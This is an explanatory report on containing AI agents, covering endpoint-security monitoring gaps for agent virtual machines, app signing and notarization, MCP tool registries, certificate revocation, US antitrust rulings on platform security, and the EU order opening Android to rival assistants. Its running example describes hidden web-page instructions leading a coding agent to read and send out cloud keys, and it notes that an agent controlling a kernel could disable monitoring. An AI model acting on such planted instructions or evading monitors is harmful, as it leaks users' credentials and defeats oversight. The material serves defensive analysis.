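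This openness helps independent suppliers, but an attacker with administrator rights can also use eBPF or remove the monitor. The kernel's checks are also imperfect. In 2024 Red Hat warned customers that Falcon's eBPF program could trigger a bug in one of Red Hat's kernels and crash the computer.

| | Windows endpoint security platform | Apple's Endpoint Security | Linux eBPF and security modules |
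|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Files, processes, the registry and access to other processes | Files, processes and other system activity | Most kernel activity, including network connections |
| Blocking in advance | By rules the product uploads | By the product's answer to each request | By programs attached to security hooks, where available |
| Who admits a supplier | Microsoft | Apple, then the user or employer | The computer's administrator |
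| Can suppliers still add kernel code? | Yes | Only if the user lowers the Mac's security | Yes |

### Why EDR could not monitor Cowork

None of these interfaces lets a security product on the host see inside a virtual machine. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why their EDR products could not monitor Claude's activity. Anthropic explained that the virtual machine containing Claude also kept the EDR software out. The software could detect a hypervisor process on the host, but it could not inspect the programs and files inside the virtual machine.

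Anthropic's partial remedy is to let administrators export Cowork's event logs in a standard format. Administrators retrieve the logs after the events, so an EDR product cannot use them to block a command. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. The logs also may not reveal an attack. Anthropic warns that if hidden instructions lead an agent to send data out through a permitted tool, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

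An EDR product should be able to monitor Cowork's control loop and local MCP servers, which now run on the host, but not the code that Claude runs inside the virtual machine. A company could ask to install its EDR product there, but the product would share a kernel with the agent, and the agent could disable the product if it took control of that kernel. A live feed from the virtual machine's outer layers would be safer, but Anthropic or the hypervisor's maker would have to provide it.

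### What an outsider would need to know

If the agent in the dependency update runs directly on a laptop, an EDR product could already stop it, and any process it started, from opening the cloud key file. This would cover Claude Code's built-in Read tool, which Claude Code's own command sandbox does not. The operating system would only have to give the EDR product a reliable way to tell which processes belong to the agent and a chance to refuse the request before the file opens.

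Windows makes it easier to attribute processes to agents in session containers, which have their own identity. When an agent runs in the user's own session, a security product has to trace each process back to the agent that started it, and may lose track when the agent asks a service such as Docker to do the work.

A rule about one file is fairly crude, though, because some updates need the cloud keys. To determine whether a particular use is legitimate, an outside product would need information on what the user requested, which tool the agent is about to use and with what arguments, and whether the agent has recently read text from an untrusted source. It would need this information before the agent acts, and it would need the power to stop the action. It would need the same information about work inside virtual machines and on remote servers.

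Agent runtimes have most of this information, and some expose part of it. Claude Code, for example, can run a customer's own program before a tool call and let that program block the call. The program receives the tool's name and arguments, but the customer has to trust Claude Code to run it every time. This mechanism also works only for Claude Code. A shell command that the customer's program has approved can start other programs that the runtime never reports, so a security product would also need the kernel's events.

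Microsoft comes closest to monitoring both agents and the computers they run on. Defender, which monitors the computer as a whole, now has a feature that inspects "critical points in the agent loop" of agents running on Windows. But the areas Microsoft lists for its new endpoint security platform do not include an agent's instructions or tool calls. Apple's Endpoint Security and Linux's hooks do not report them either, so no major desktop platform yet gives independent suppliers everything they would need.

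Whether Defender's competitors can get the same view of the agent loop may depend on how Defender gets it. If Defender uses a programming interface in Windows, Microsoft's 2009 promise of parity would give competitors a good argument for access, provided the promise is still in effect. If Defender connects directly to each agent instead, the promise would not apply, and competitors would have to ask the agents' makers for access.

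## Who may admit software: signing, notarization and agent registries

Security companies need Microsoft's or Apple's permission to use the interfaces that EDR products depend on. Platform owners also influence which ordinary programs users can install. Apple scans Mac apps before they first run, Google has started requiring Android developers to identify themselves, and Microsoft is building a registry of tools for AI agents. Approval in advance works best for software that behaves the same way after the check as before, which agents often don't do.

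### How Apple admits Mac software

Since 2019, macOS has by default required two things of new apps from outside the App Store: a developer's signature and Apple's notarization. Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* describes most of the process:

1. The developer obtains a Developer ID certificate from Apple. It links a cryptographic key to a particular developer account, but it is no evidence that the developer is honest.
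2. The developer signs the finished app with the private half of that key. A Mac can then detect any change to the app since signing. The signature cannot reveal whether the app was harmful to begin with, or whether a thief was using the key.
3. The developer uploads the app to Apple's notary service, an automated system that scans it for malicious content and checks the signature. This usually takes less than an hour. It is much narrower than App Review, the examination that App Store apps go through.
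4. If the service finds no problem, it issues a ticket. The developer can attach the ticket to the app, and Apple also publishes it online. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, notarization proves that Apple received a copy of the code and found no known malware in it.
5. When someone first opens the app, a part of macOS called Gatekeeper looks for the ticket. It then shows the user some information about the app and asks whether to open it.
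6. If an app turns out to be malicious, or someone steals a developer's key, Apple can revoke the ticket for one version or the certificate behind all of them.

### Malware with Apple's approval

An attacker can get past Apple's notarization scan by leaving the most harmful code out of the app and downloading it later. *From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, 2025) describes a signed and notarized app, found by the security company Jamf, that posed as the installer for a messaging service. Once opened, the app downloaded a known data-stealing script from the attacker's server, removed the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files, ran the script and deleted it. Jamf reported the developer account to Apple, and the certificate used to sign the app no longer works.

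Jamf's *Signed and stealing* describes a notarized version of another data stealer, Odyssey. In July 2026 researchers at Jamf reported CrashStealer, which imitated Apple's crash reporter to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Palmer's *New MacOS Malware Exploits Legitimate Developer ID* (2026) reports that it used a legitimate Developer ID, and iTnews' *Apple-notarised CrashStealer malware poses as macOS crash-reporting app* reports that Apple had notarized it.

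These cases show that some malware passes the scan, but not how much the scan stops. Notarization also forces attackers to obtain a developer account, which they lose when caught.

A legitimate app can also be changed after approval. SC Media's *macOS Gatekeeper vulnerability allows app replacement* (2026) reports that malicious code already running on a Mac could replace a downloaded app without triggering a new prompt, and that Apple closed the researchers' report.

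### What Apple may check in the EU

On iPhones and iPads, Apple's notarization is a broader review than on the Mac. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platform companies, requires Apple to allow apps from outside its App Store. Apple still notarizes every such app, using automated checks and human reviewers.

MacRumors' *This is How Notarization Will Work for iOS Apps* (2024) lists what Apple said it would check. Apps must describe their developer, capabilities and costs accurately and be free of serious bugs. They must not promote physical harm, spread malware or download executable code.

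Apple's *About alternative app distribution* defends notarization as a baseline review for security, privacy and device integrity. Apple argues that other distribution channels bring more malware, fraud and pirated software, and that installing apps from unknown developers adds to the risk. App Store apps, including any that contain an agent, go through the full App Review, which also enforces content and commerce policies, according to Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union*.

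The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2025) disagrees, calling notarization of mobile apps illegal under the Digital Markets Act and accusing Apple of unfairly excluding free software. In October 2025, civil-society groups used Article 19's *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025) to ask the European Commission to investigate the notarization system. The Commission was already investigating Apple's business terms and had left open the possibility of investigating notarization too.

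The Act lets Apple protect its operating system with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. A malware scan meets that standard fairly easily. Checking how an app presents its price is harder to justify as protection for the operating system, although a misleading price can hurt users.

### Google's developer verification for Android

Google's new scheme for Android checks who is responsible for an app, while a separate service, Play Protect, scans for malware. To register, most developers provide government identification and pay a fee, reported as $25 in Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026). They also have to register their apps' identifiers and show that they hold the signing keys. Writing for Google in *Android developer verification*, Forsythe (2026) argues that these requirements stop malicious developers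 from hiding behind anonymity. The requirements should also make it harder for those developers to return after Google catches them.

The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Google will start extending them worldwide in January 2027, and over several months they will cover every source of apps on certified devices, which ship with Google's services. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) cites an estimate that certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China.

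People can still install unregistered apps, but Google has made it slow. According to *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026), the user turns on a setting in the developer options, unlocks the device, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the device and waits 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. The delay is meant to thwart scammers who urge victims to install something immediately. It does not apply to apps installed from a computer with Android's debugging tool, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026).

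Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rules, objects that malware authors can register too, while dissidents and independent developers often can't. It also points out that the bypass runs through Google Play Services, which Google updates separately from Android. Google could therefore tighten or remove the bypass without an Android update.

F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, compiles other people's source code and signs the result with its own key. According to It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer*, F-Droid cannot register these apps without claiming identifiers that belong to their developers, and it refuses to make volunteers identify themselves to Google. F-Droid has warned that Google's rule will end projects like it "as we know them today". Mehta (2026) reports in *NewPipe, other open-source apps are preparing users for Google's sideloading crackdown*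 that the developers of NewPipe, an app for watching YouTube without advertisements, also refuse to comply.

Google has made some concessions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without paying or showing identification. Google has also published instructions for registering open-source apps. These help developers who are willing to register, but F-Droid argues that developers should not have to register.

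By November, registered apps accounted for over 99% of Android installs, according to Google. Popular apps dominate that figure, and Google had automatically registered nearly all the apps in its own store. For installs from outside the store, Forsythe claimed in June only that "a large majority" were of registered apps. The 99% figure suggests that most people will notice little change, but it does not measure how many scams the rules prevent. The critics' figures are also weak evidence. In a poll by the website Android Authority, 82% of respondents called the bypass process overkill or said it made Android less open, but the site's readers are unusually interested in Android.

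Identity checks probably do make it more expensive for a banned developer to start again. They are much less useful against a first offence.

### Why approval fits agents badly

The coding agent in the running example could pass all these checks because its maker has a verified identity and the program contains no malware. The hidden instructions arrive later, when the agent reads the library's web page. To follow them on a Mac, the agent can open the key file and send its contents with standard tools that Apple ships and signs, so the keys leak even though every program involved is approved.

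The fake messaging app similarly ran instructions that it fetched after Apple's scan. Coding agents do this as part of their normal work. A rule against downloading executable code, like Apple's for iPhone apps, would block that malware but also stop an agent from updating a library.

Scanning each command instead would not solve the problem. Notarization checks for known malware, and a command that sends a file to a server may be what the developer asked for.

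Agents also use tools for which a one-time approval is not enough. Anthropic points out that a customer can read the code of a locally installed tool and keep using the same version. A hosted MCP server runs on someone else's computer, and its owner can change it after the customer approves it. Even an unchanged tool can deliver malicious text. For example, a GitHub connector may pass every malware check and then load a project description containing hidden instructions.

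Signing is still useful for containment because a rule about Codex only works if the system can reliably recognise Codex. Otherwise, malware could use the agent's name to get the agent's permissions.

### Registries for agent tools

Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) proposed a central registry of MCP servers that meet basic security criteria, and a preview followed that November. An agent can look up available tools in the registry on a Windows computer, and its requests to those tools then go through a proxy. Microsoft's *Furthering Windows as the premier platform for developers* (2025) explains that the proxy verifies which program is calling, applies the permissions and logs the interaction. By default, local servers from the registry run in a separate session with access only to approved resources.

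Under the default security policy, the registry offers a server to agents only if its supplier has packaged and signed it properly and declared what it needs to do, and if Windows can contain it. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes a second policy that lets developers relax these checks for testing. Employers can choose which policy applies to each group of computers. According to Microsoft's *MCP server overview*, users can also get around the checks with a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors", which makes tools available that could not otherwise appear in the registry.

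The proxy is more useful than the list because it checks every call, whereas notarization happens once for each version of an app. An administrator can therefore withdraw access from a tool that starts to misbehave. But for a remote server, Windows can only control and log the calls, and can't contain the server's own code.

The security company Origin notes that registration is also optional. An agent that connects directly to an unregistered server bypasses the proxy, so the system does not meet Anderson's requirement that the check always take place. Microsoft's *MCP containment* still carries a warning that the product may change substantially before its commercial release.

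Anthropic has a directory of connectors, which link Claude to other services, and keeps reviewing them after listing them. It advises customers to treat anything outside the directory as untrusted and to test it on fake data first. Ongoing review suits remote tools better than a single inspection, but a tool can still change between reviews. Anthropic's reviews are for its own products, so a company that uses agents from several vendors may have to rely on several directories. The Windows registry could serve all those agents on one computer if their makers chose to use it.

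### Who holds the emergency stop

Revocation suits agents better than approval because nobody has to predict what the software will do. OpenAI has had to use it. On 31 March 2026 an attacker compromised Axios, a widely used library, and an automated job at OpenAI downloaded and ran the malicious version. OpenAI's *Axios developer tool compromise* reports that this job had access to the certificate and notarization material for several Mac apps, including ChatGPT and Codex. An attacker who stole the certificate and notarization material might have been able to pass off malware as Codex.

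A later attack involved TanStack, another supplier of software libraries. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, OpenAI describes replacing its certificates and working with platform companies to stop new notarizations under the old ones. It planned to revoke the old certificates fully on 12 June, after which macOS would block new downloads and launches of apps signed with them. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but its customers still had to update their apps.

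Revoking a certificate works well against a fake copy of Codex with its own certificate. But if a web page has misled the real Codex, revoking OpenAI's certificate would disable the app for every Mac user to stop one attack, and it would not recover any stolen keys. Blocking the attacker's server or cancelling the stolen credentials would do less damage.

A model vendor can stop an agent by refusing its requests to the model, and an employer can stop one by removing it from company computers. The operating-system maker has the broadest power because it can block any supplier's software on every computer that runs its system. OpenAI could decide to retire its certificate, but it relied on Apple's software to block the apps signed with it.

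Microsoft wants agents that integrate with Windows to carry a trusted signature so that it can block those that are malicious or "poorly behaved". A poorly behaved agent could be one that keeps deleting files by mistake, which Microsoft would have good reason to block. But Microsoft also offers its own agents, and it could use the same rule as an excuse to block a competitor. The same conflict of interest comes up in the US lawsuits over Apple's App Store and the EU's order on rival AI assistants for Android. Microsoft could reduce the risk by publishing specific grounds for revoking a signature and letting suppliers appeal to someone outside the company. The appeal could come after the block, so it would not slow the response to a real attack.

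## How US courts have weighed platform security against competition

A platform owner that blocks a competitor's software in the name of security may be protecting its users, its own sales or both. US courts have considered this problem in cases about web browsers and app stores. Judges have accepted security as a legitimate reason for a restriction, but the result has often depended on which side had the burden of proof.

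### The rule of reason

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It also prohibits a company from protecting a monopoly by shutting out competitors instead of offering a better product. A few practices, such as price-fixing, are always illegal. Courts judge most others by the rule of reason, which the Congressional Research Service's *Appeals Court Holds That Apple's “Walled Garden” Does Not Violate Federal Antitrust Law* describes as a series of steps:

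1. The plaintiff has to show that the restriction substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing choice. Harm to a single competitor is not enough.
2. The defendant then has to give a justification, such as making its product safer and so more attractive. The reason has to be genuine, not a pretext.
3. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff has to show that a less restrictive alternative could achieve the same benefit.
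4. If the plaintiff cannot, some courts still balance the harm against the benefit.

Few platform owners have to defend a security claim this way. Courts had decided 90% of rule-of-reason cases since 1977 at the first step, according to a brief the Supreme Court cited in 2021.

### United States v. Microsoft: reasons need details

In 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states accused Microsoft of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. Programs written for a browser could run on any operating system that had it, so a popular browser such as Netscape Navigator could have made Windows easier to replace. Microsoft responded partly by building its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows and by limiting what PC makers could change.

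In 2001 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, examined these restrictions one by one.

| Restriction | Microsoft's reason | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Internet Explorer off the list of removable programs | General claims about integration | Illegal |
| Putting browser code in the same files as essential Windows code | General claims about integration | Illegal |
| Sometimes opening Internet Explorer when the user had chosen another browser | Some Windows features needed technology that Navigator lacked | Allowed |
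| Stopping PC makers from removing Microsoft's icons | Copyright and a consistent product | Illegal |
| Stopping PC makers from automatically replacing the Windows desktop | Copyright and a consistent product | Allowed |

The judges were reluctant to second-guess product design, but they would not accept a benefit that Microsoft merely asserted. Microsoft won on the issue of overriding the user's choice of browser because it named specific features, such as Windows Update, and the government offered no rebuttal. The court never established that the override was necessary. Microsoft's reasons were about compatibility, but a court would apply the same steps to a security claim.

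Microsoft also argued that Netscape could still reach customers in other ways. The court rejected this because Microsoft had closed off the most cost-efficient ones.

The trial judge had separately ruled that bundling the browser with Windows was automatically illegal. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, reasoning that operating-system makers often absorb features that used to be separate products, and that developers benefit when they can count on every computer having them. The court sent the claim back for a full rule-of-reason analysis, and the government dropped the claim.

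The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) set out the settlement that ended the case against Microsoft. Microsoft had to disclose the Windows interfaces that its own browser and similar products used. It could withhold details, such as keys, whose disclosure would compromise the security of particular antivirus or authentication systems. Before licensing interfaces related to those systems, it could require a company to show a reasonable business need, meet objective standards and pay for outside testing. If Windows overrode a user's choice of product for technical reasons, Microsoft had to explain those reasons to any developer who asked. Three software experts helped enforce these terms, which expired in 2011 and were separate from Microsoft's 2009 undertaking to the EU.

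### Epic v. Apple: security as a selling point

Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over two rules that required iPhone developers to distribute their apps through the App Store and use Apple's payment system for digital purchases. A federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, heard the case without a jury and ruled mostly for Apple in 2021. The Ninth Circuit, the regional appeals court, upheld nearly all of that ruling in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023).

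Epic passed the first step. Apple had more than half of the market for mobile-game transactions, and its operating margins on the App Store had exceeded 75% for years. Its rules also kept out stores that could have competed on price or privacy.

Apple then argued that a closed store made its devices safer and therefore more attractive, relying largely on evidence of what customers wanted. In surveys, 50–62% of iPhone users and 76–89% of iPad users said security and privacy were important to their purchase. Epic's chief executive testified that he had bought an iPhone partly for this reason. Both courts accepted Apple's justification as genuine. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that security was a way for Apple to compete, because customers could choose between its closed system and Android's more open one. The court contrasted this with a 1978 case in which an engineers' association had made an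 impermissible argument, that competition itself was too dangerous because competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

Epic lost at the third step, where it had to show that its milder alternative, the Mac's notarization system, would be "virtually as effective" without costing Apple significantly more. Notarization involves no human reviewer who might notice, for example, that a tic-tac-toe game requests access to the camera and health data. Epic's security expert had not considered fraud and conceded that automated checks do not protect users from attacks that trick them. Apple's own evidence was fairly weak, but Epic had the burden of proof. The trial judge found only "some evidence" that Macs had more malware than iPhones, and Apple relied on anecdotes about reviewers catching new kinds of attack.

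Epic also suggested that Apple could keep its human reviewers and let developers distribute the approved apps elsewhere. The Ninth Circuit agreed that this would be just as secure but rejected it because Epic had not explained how Apple would be paid for developers' use of its technology. The ruling therefore does not establish that security requires a single store.

The security argument for Apple's payment system was weaker still. The trial judge had accepted it despite finding that Apple had not shown how its process differed from others. The Ninth Circuit found those two conclusions hard to reconcile, but avoided deciding the point by again relying on Apple's right to payment.

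The American Antitrust Institute's *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* criticises the test for alternatives as relatively demanding and notes that Apple already used the rejected system on its own computers. In its *Petition* (2023) to the Supreme Court, Epic argued that appeals courts disagree about whether an alternative may impose extra costs on the defendant, and about whether a restriction can be upheld if its harms far outweigh its benefits. The Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, leaving both questions open.

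### Apple's warnings and fees

Epic did win on one point. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the trial judge found that Apple violated California's Unfair Competition Law by stopping developers from directing users to other ways to pay, and issued a nationwide injunction against the practice.

Apple began allowing links to outside payment pages in January 2024, but it charged a commission of up to 27% on the resulting purchases and showed a full-screen warning to users who followed a link. On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt for deliberately defying the injunction. She compared Apple's explanations with its internal documents, in which employees discussed how to make the warning sound scary. On that evidence, the warning's purpose was to protect Apple's revenue. Her order, reprinted in a Supreme Court filing (Apple, 2026), also referred the matter to federal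 prosecutors for possible criminal contempt.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but reversed a complete ban on commissions for these purchases. In August 2026 Apple proposed a 15% commission, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*.

The Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal of the contempt finding, limited to one legal question, as iClarified's *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling* (2026) reports. Apple argues that courts should not punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an injunction, according to Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*. Levytam (2026), in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, lists Microsoft and Spotify among the companies supporting Epic. The appeal, which was pending in early December,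 concerns Apple's compliance with the injunction, so it is unlikely to change the earlier ruling on the security of a closed store.

### Epic v. Google: an open system with closed deals

Android has long let people install apps from outside Google's store, but in Epic v. Google a jury found in December 2023 that Google had broken antitrust law, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in July 2025. Google had argued that its practices kept users safe and helped Android compete with the iPhone. *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that Google discouraged device makers from promoting or preloading other stores and tried to hide this.

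The jury did not explain its decision. It may have disbelieved Google's security claims, thought that milder measures would have worked, or decided that the harm outweighed the benefit. The two Epic cases also involved different markets and evidence, so they don't show that courts prefer closed platforms. But Epic could challenge Google's deals with device makers, while Apple needed no such deals because it makes its own phones.

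Judge James Donato's October 2024 injunction requires Google to carry rival stores in Google Play and give them access to its catalogue of apps. Google may check the stores for safety, but its checks must be comparable to those it already applies to apps in its own store. If a store challenges a requirement, Google has to prove that the requirement is strictly necessary and narrowly tailored, whereas in the Apple case Epic had to prove that a milder measure would work.

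Google and Epic proposed replacing the injunction with a milder settlement but withdrew the proposal in July 2026. Google then said it would carry rival stores in the US from 22 July, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*. The stores must block malware and let users update and uninstall apps. The injunction lasts three years, and Judge Donato wants monthly compliance reports, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*.

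In August, Judge Donato found "anti-competitive friction" in the steps for reaching rival app stores, according to Law360's *'Anticompetitive Friction'*. *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google had a week to remove extra taps and warning screens. As in the Apple contempt case, the judge considered how warnings affected competitors as well as their stated purpose.

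### The Justice Department's case against Apple

The case closest to a dispute over agents has not reached a verdict. In March 2024 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple, alleging that it illegally maintained a smartphone monopoly. Their complaints included that Apple reserved the iPhone's tap-to-pay hardware for its own digital wallet and gave competitors' smartwatches worse access to the phone than its own watch had. They accused Apple of using privacy and security as an "elastic shield" that it could adjust to suit its business. Apple answered that the suit "threatens the very principles that set iPhone apart" (Miller, 2025, *Apple slams DOJ lawsuit*).

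A judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025, but judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. No court has yet tested Apple's security claims in the case, and both sides are still gathering evidence. A court-appointed official has let Apple find out how agencies such as the Pentagon and the CIA buy phones, according to Law360's *DOJ Can't Get Rethink On Apple Peek Into Fed Phone-Buying*. Apple could use what it learns to argue that customers with high standards value its security, much as it used surveys against Epic.

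The Irish Times' *Apple in early settlement talks with US justice department over antitrust case* (2026) reported in July that Apple had made several offers that year to settle the case. But by October the two sides were disputing whether the government could collect newer documents, according to AppleInsider's *Apple & DOJ antitrust suit reaches impasse over document collection* (2026).

### What might carry over to AI agents

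As of early December 2026, no US court is known to have decided whether an operating-system maker may reserve containment or privileged access for its own agent, so how the earlier rulings would apply can only be inferred.

Suppose attacks like the one in the dependency update become common, and an operating-system maker responds by letting only its own coding agent work in a developer's real folders. Codex and Claude Code have to run in a container too restrictive for them to finish ordinary jobs. The company argues that it can vouch only for an agent it built.

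A competitor would first have to show harm to competition in a properly defined market. This would probably be easier against Windows, which runs most desktop computers, than against macOS. Epic failed to persuade the courts that iPhone apps were a separate market because it had no evidence that buyers were unaware of Apple's restrictions. A restriction imposed after people had bought their computers would be easier to challenge on this ground.

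The competitor would also face a general US rule, which the Supreme Court reaffirmed in 2004, that even a monopolist usually has no duty to help its rivals. An agent maker asking for an interface that the operating-system maker has never offered anyone would have a weak case. Its case would be stronger if the operating-system maker had withdrawn existing access or stopped PC makers from installing competing agents, as Microsoft did with browsers.

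Security would probably count as a justification, because customers want protection from misled agents. But after the Microsoft ruling, a general claim that integration is safer should not be enough. The company would have to identify something its own agent does that others do not, such as reporting every tool call to the operating system before acting. Even that might only justify requiring competitors' agents to do the same.

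The competitor could then propose giving the same access to any agent that passes independent testing, much as the 2002 settlement allowed for antivirus interfaces. Microsoft would find this harder to oppose than Apple would, because MXC already supports competitors' agents such as Codex. But Epic lost even though Apple already used notarization on the Mac, so pointing to an existing system may not be enough. The competitor would need evidence that its alternative works, perhaps from tests that run the same attacks on both companies' agents under the same rules. It would also need an answer if the operating-system maker demanded payment for access.

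An operating-system maker would find it harder to justify reserving the container for its own agent on security grounds than reserving privileged access. A container protects the user from the agent, so denying a competitor's agent a stronger container leaves that agent's users less safe. The operating-system maker could still argue that opening the interface would expose it to attackers or be expensive to support, but it would need evidence for that too.

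*Epic v. Apple* offers limited guidance on technical restrictions. Epic did not appear to challenge code signing, which lets an iPhone refuse unapproved apps, so the courts considered only Apple's contract terms. The Microsoft ruling is more useful because the D.C. Circuit judged the design of Windows itself, and an operating-system maker would restrict agents mainly through software.

An operating-system maker might instead allow competing agents but attach warnings and delays to them. A court would probably ask whether the company's own agent triggered the same warnings when it posed the same risk, and what employees had written about the purpose of the warnings.

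Even a strong case might take too long to help. Epic sued Google in August 2020, and Google agreed to carry rival stores only in July 2026. Claude Code was released more than four years after the lawsuit began.

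## The EU order opening Android to rival AI assistants

The EU tries to avoid such delays by imposing duties on the largest platform companies in advance. The think tank Bruegel (2026) contrasts this with case-by-case antitrust enforcement, which can take a decade to produce a remedy. On 16 July 2026, less than six months after opening the case, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android features that Google's own AI services have. US courts have not yet decided a dispute like this.

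### Equal access and the integrity exception

The order applies Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, which binds companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers for an operating system. According to Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None*, the gatekeepers are Google for Android, Apple for iOS and iPadOS, and Microsoft for Windows. A gatekeeper must let other developers use, free of charge, the same hardware and software features that its own services use through the operating system. If Google's assistant, Gemini, can order a meal in a delivery app for the user, a rival assistant must be able to do it equally well.

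The article's one exception lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop this access from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features. The gatekeeper must justify those measures.

Whether an assistant threatens Android's "integrity" depends on what the term means. An assistant that altered Android's code would clearly threaten it, but one that forwarded a user's private messages to a stranger would harm the user while leaving Android working normally.

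### The 2025 decision on Apple

The Commission read the exception narrowly in March 2025, when it told Apple how to open iOS to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and watches. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) quotes the main passages.

In that decision, the Commission distinguished integrity from both security and trust. It concluded that legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access, but rejected both and kept only integrity. It also concluded that Apple could not restrict other companies merely because they were not Apple, since trust is a subjective judgement that nobody outside Apple can verify. Nor could Apple decide for itself which companies, apps or uses deserved access.

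This reading makes it harder to pass off a commercial decision as a security measure, because the gatekeeper has to identify a risk that others can check. But the Commission developed it in a case about accessories such as headphones, and it fits AI assistants less well. An assistant can read a web page and follow instructions hidden in it, for example by sending an email. The damage is then mostly to the user's data and accounts, which a strict definition of integrity might leave out.

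### Eleven features

The European Commission found that Android reserved many of the features an assistant needs almost exclusively for Gemini. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers about the order, lists four groups of features that Google must open, 11 in total. Google may limit five of these features to certified services.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Certification allowed? |
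|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Home button or navigation handle | Open when the user presses and holds it | No |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | Respond to its own wake word, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Central access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and choose to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Make unprompted suggestions based on things like screen contents and location | Yes |
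| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Carry out tasks that apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate other apps in a separate virtual window, imitating the user | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as screen brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
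| Resources | Built-in AI models | Use the models already on the phone on the same terms as Google's services | No |
| Resources | Other AI models | Install and run its own models with the same hardware access as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Wolters Kluwer counts 12 features, probably because the draft listed access to Google's own apps separately. The Commission's list puts that access under structured integration, which covers Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone.

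The three action features matter most for containment. With structured integration, apps declare the tasks they offer, much as they do with Apple's App Intents. Screen automation is harder to supervise because the assistant works through taps and text in a window, and the same tap might confirm a pizza order or a bank transfer. Android currently reserves this feature, called Computer Control, for Google's services.

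The user has to agree before an assistant gets any of this access. But for live input from the microphone, camera and screen, Google cannot also demand certification, even though an assistant with that input could learn a lot about the user. The Commission may have thought certification less necessary here because ordinary Android apps can already ask to use the microphone and camera. The Commission requires the same conditions for consent and awareness that apply to Google's services.

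Google must open all 11 features at no charge on every Android phone, including those from other manufacturers, and cannot make access depend on the assistant being the phone's default. It must not add unnecessary settings or steps. When Google adds a function to one of these features for its own services, it must give rivals that function at the same time. The order mostly specifies results and leaves the engineering to Google.

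### How a rival gets certified

The Commission describes the five restrictions as exceptional, and justifies them by the sensitivity of the features. Google may set conditions on privacy, security and integrity, but they must be objective and non-discriminatory, and it cannot add commercial ones. The timetable is as follows:

1. By 1 February 2027, Google publishes draft terms for other companies and the Commission to comment on.
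2. By 1 May 2027, it publishes the final terms and begins accepting applications.
3. Each assessment has to finish within four weeks of the application's arrival.
4. By 1 August 2027, Google makes the features available in Android 18, the next major version.
5. By 1 August 2028, Android 19 lets several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

A company that applies on the first day should therefore have an answer by the end of May, two months before the main deadline. But it will have only three months between the final terms and that deadline to fix anything that fails.

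The Commission says that independent third parties will certify assistants "along with Google". In Wolters Kluwer's account of the order, Google has a much larger role than this suggests. Google writes the conditions, approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted features if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause serious and immediate harm to users.

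Some of the conditions are vague. An assistant may have to show "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act on a user's intentions, and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer may have to keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for testing the assistant's resilience. Services that are not AI assistants can request access through a separate process.

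### Apple's objections to the draft

The European Commission gave Google a larger role after a public consultation on the draft it published on 27 April. The draft opened the features to all apps for all uses. If Google wanted apps vetted, neutral outsiders had to do it, apply the same rules to Google, and offer independent dispute resolution. The vetting could cover only apps distributed through Google's own store.

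Apple (2026) criticised this draft in a filing of 13 May, saying it was not prepared to accept such trade-offs for iOS. The order does not bind Apple, but Article 6(7) does, so the Commission could later ask for similar access to the iPhone.

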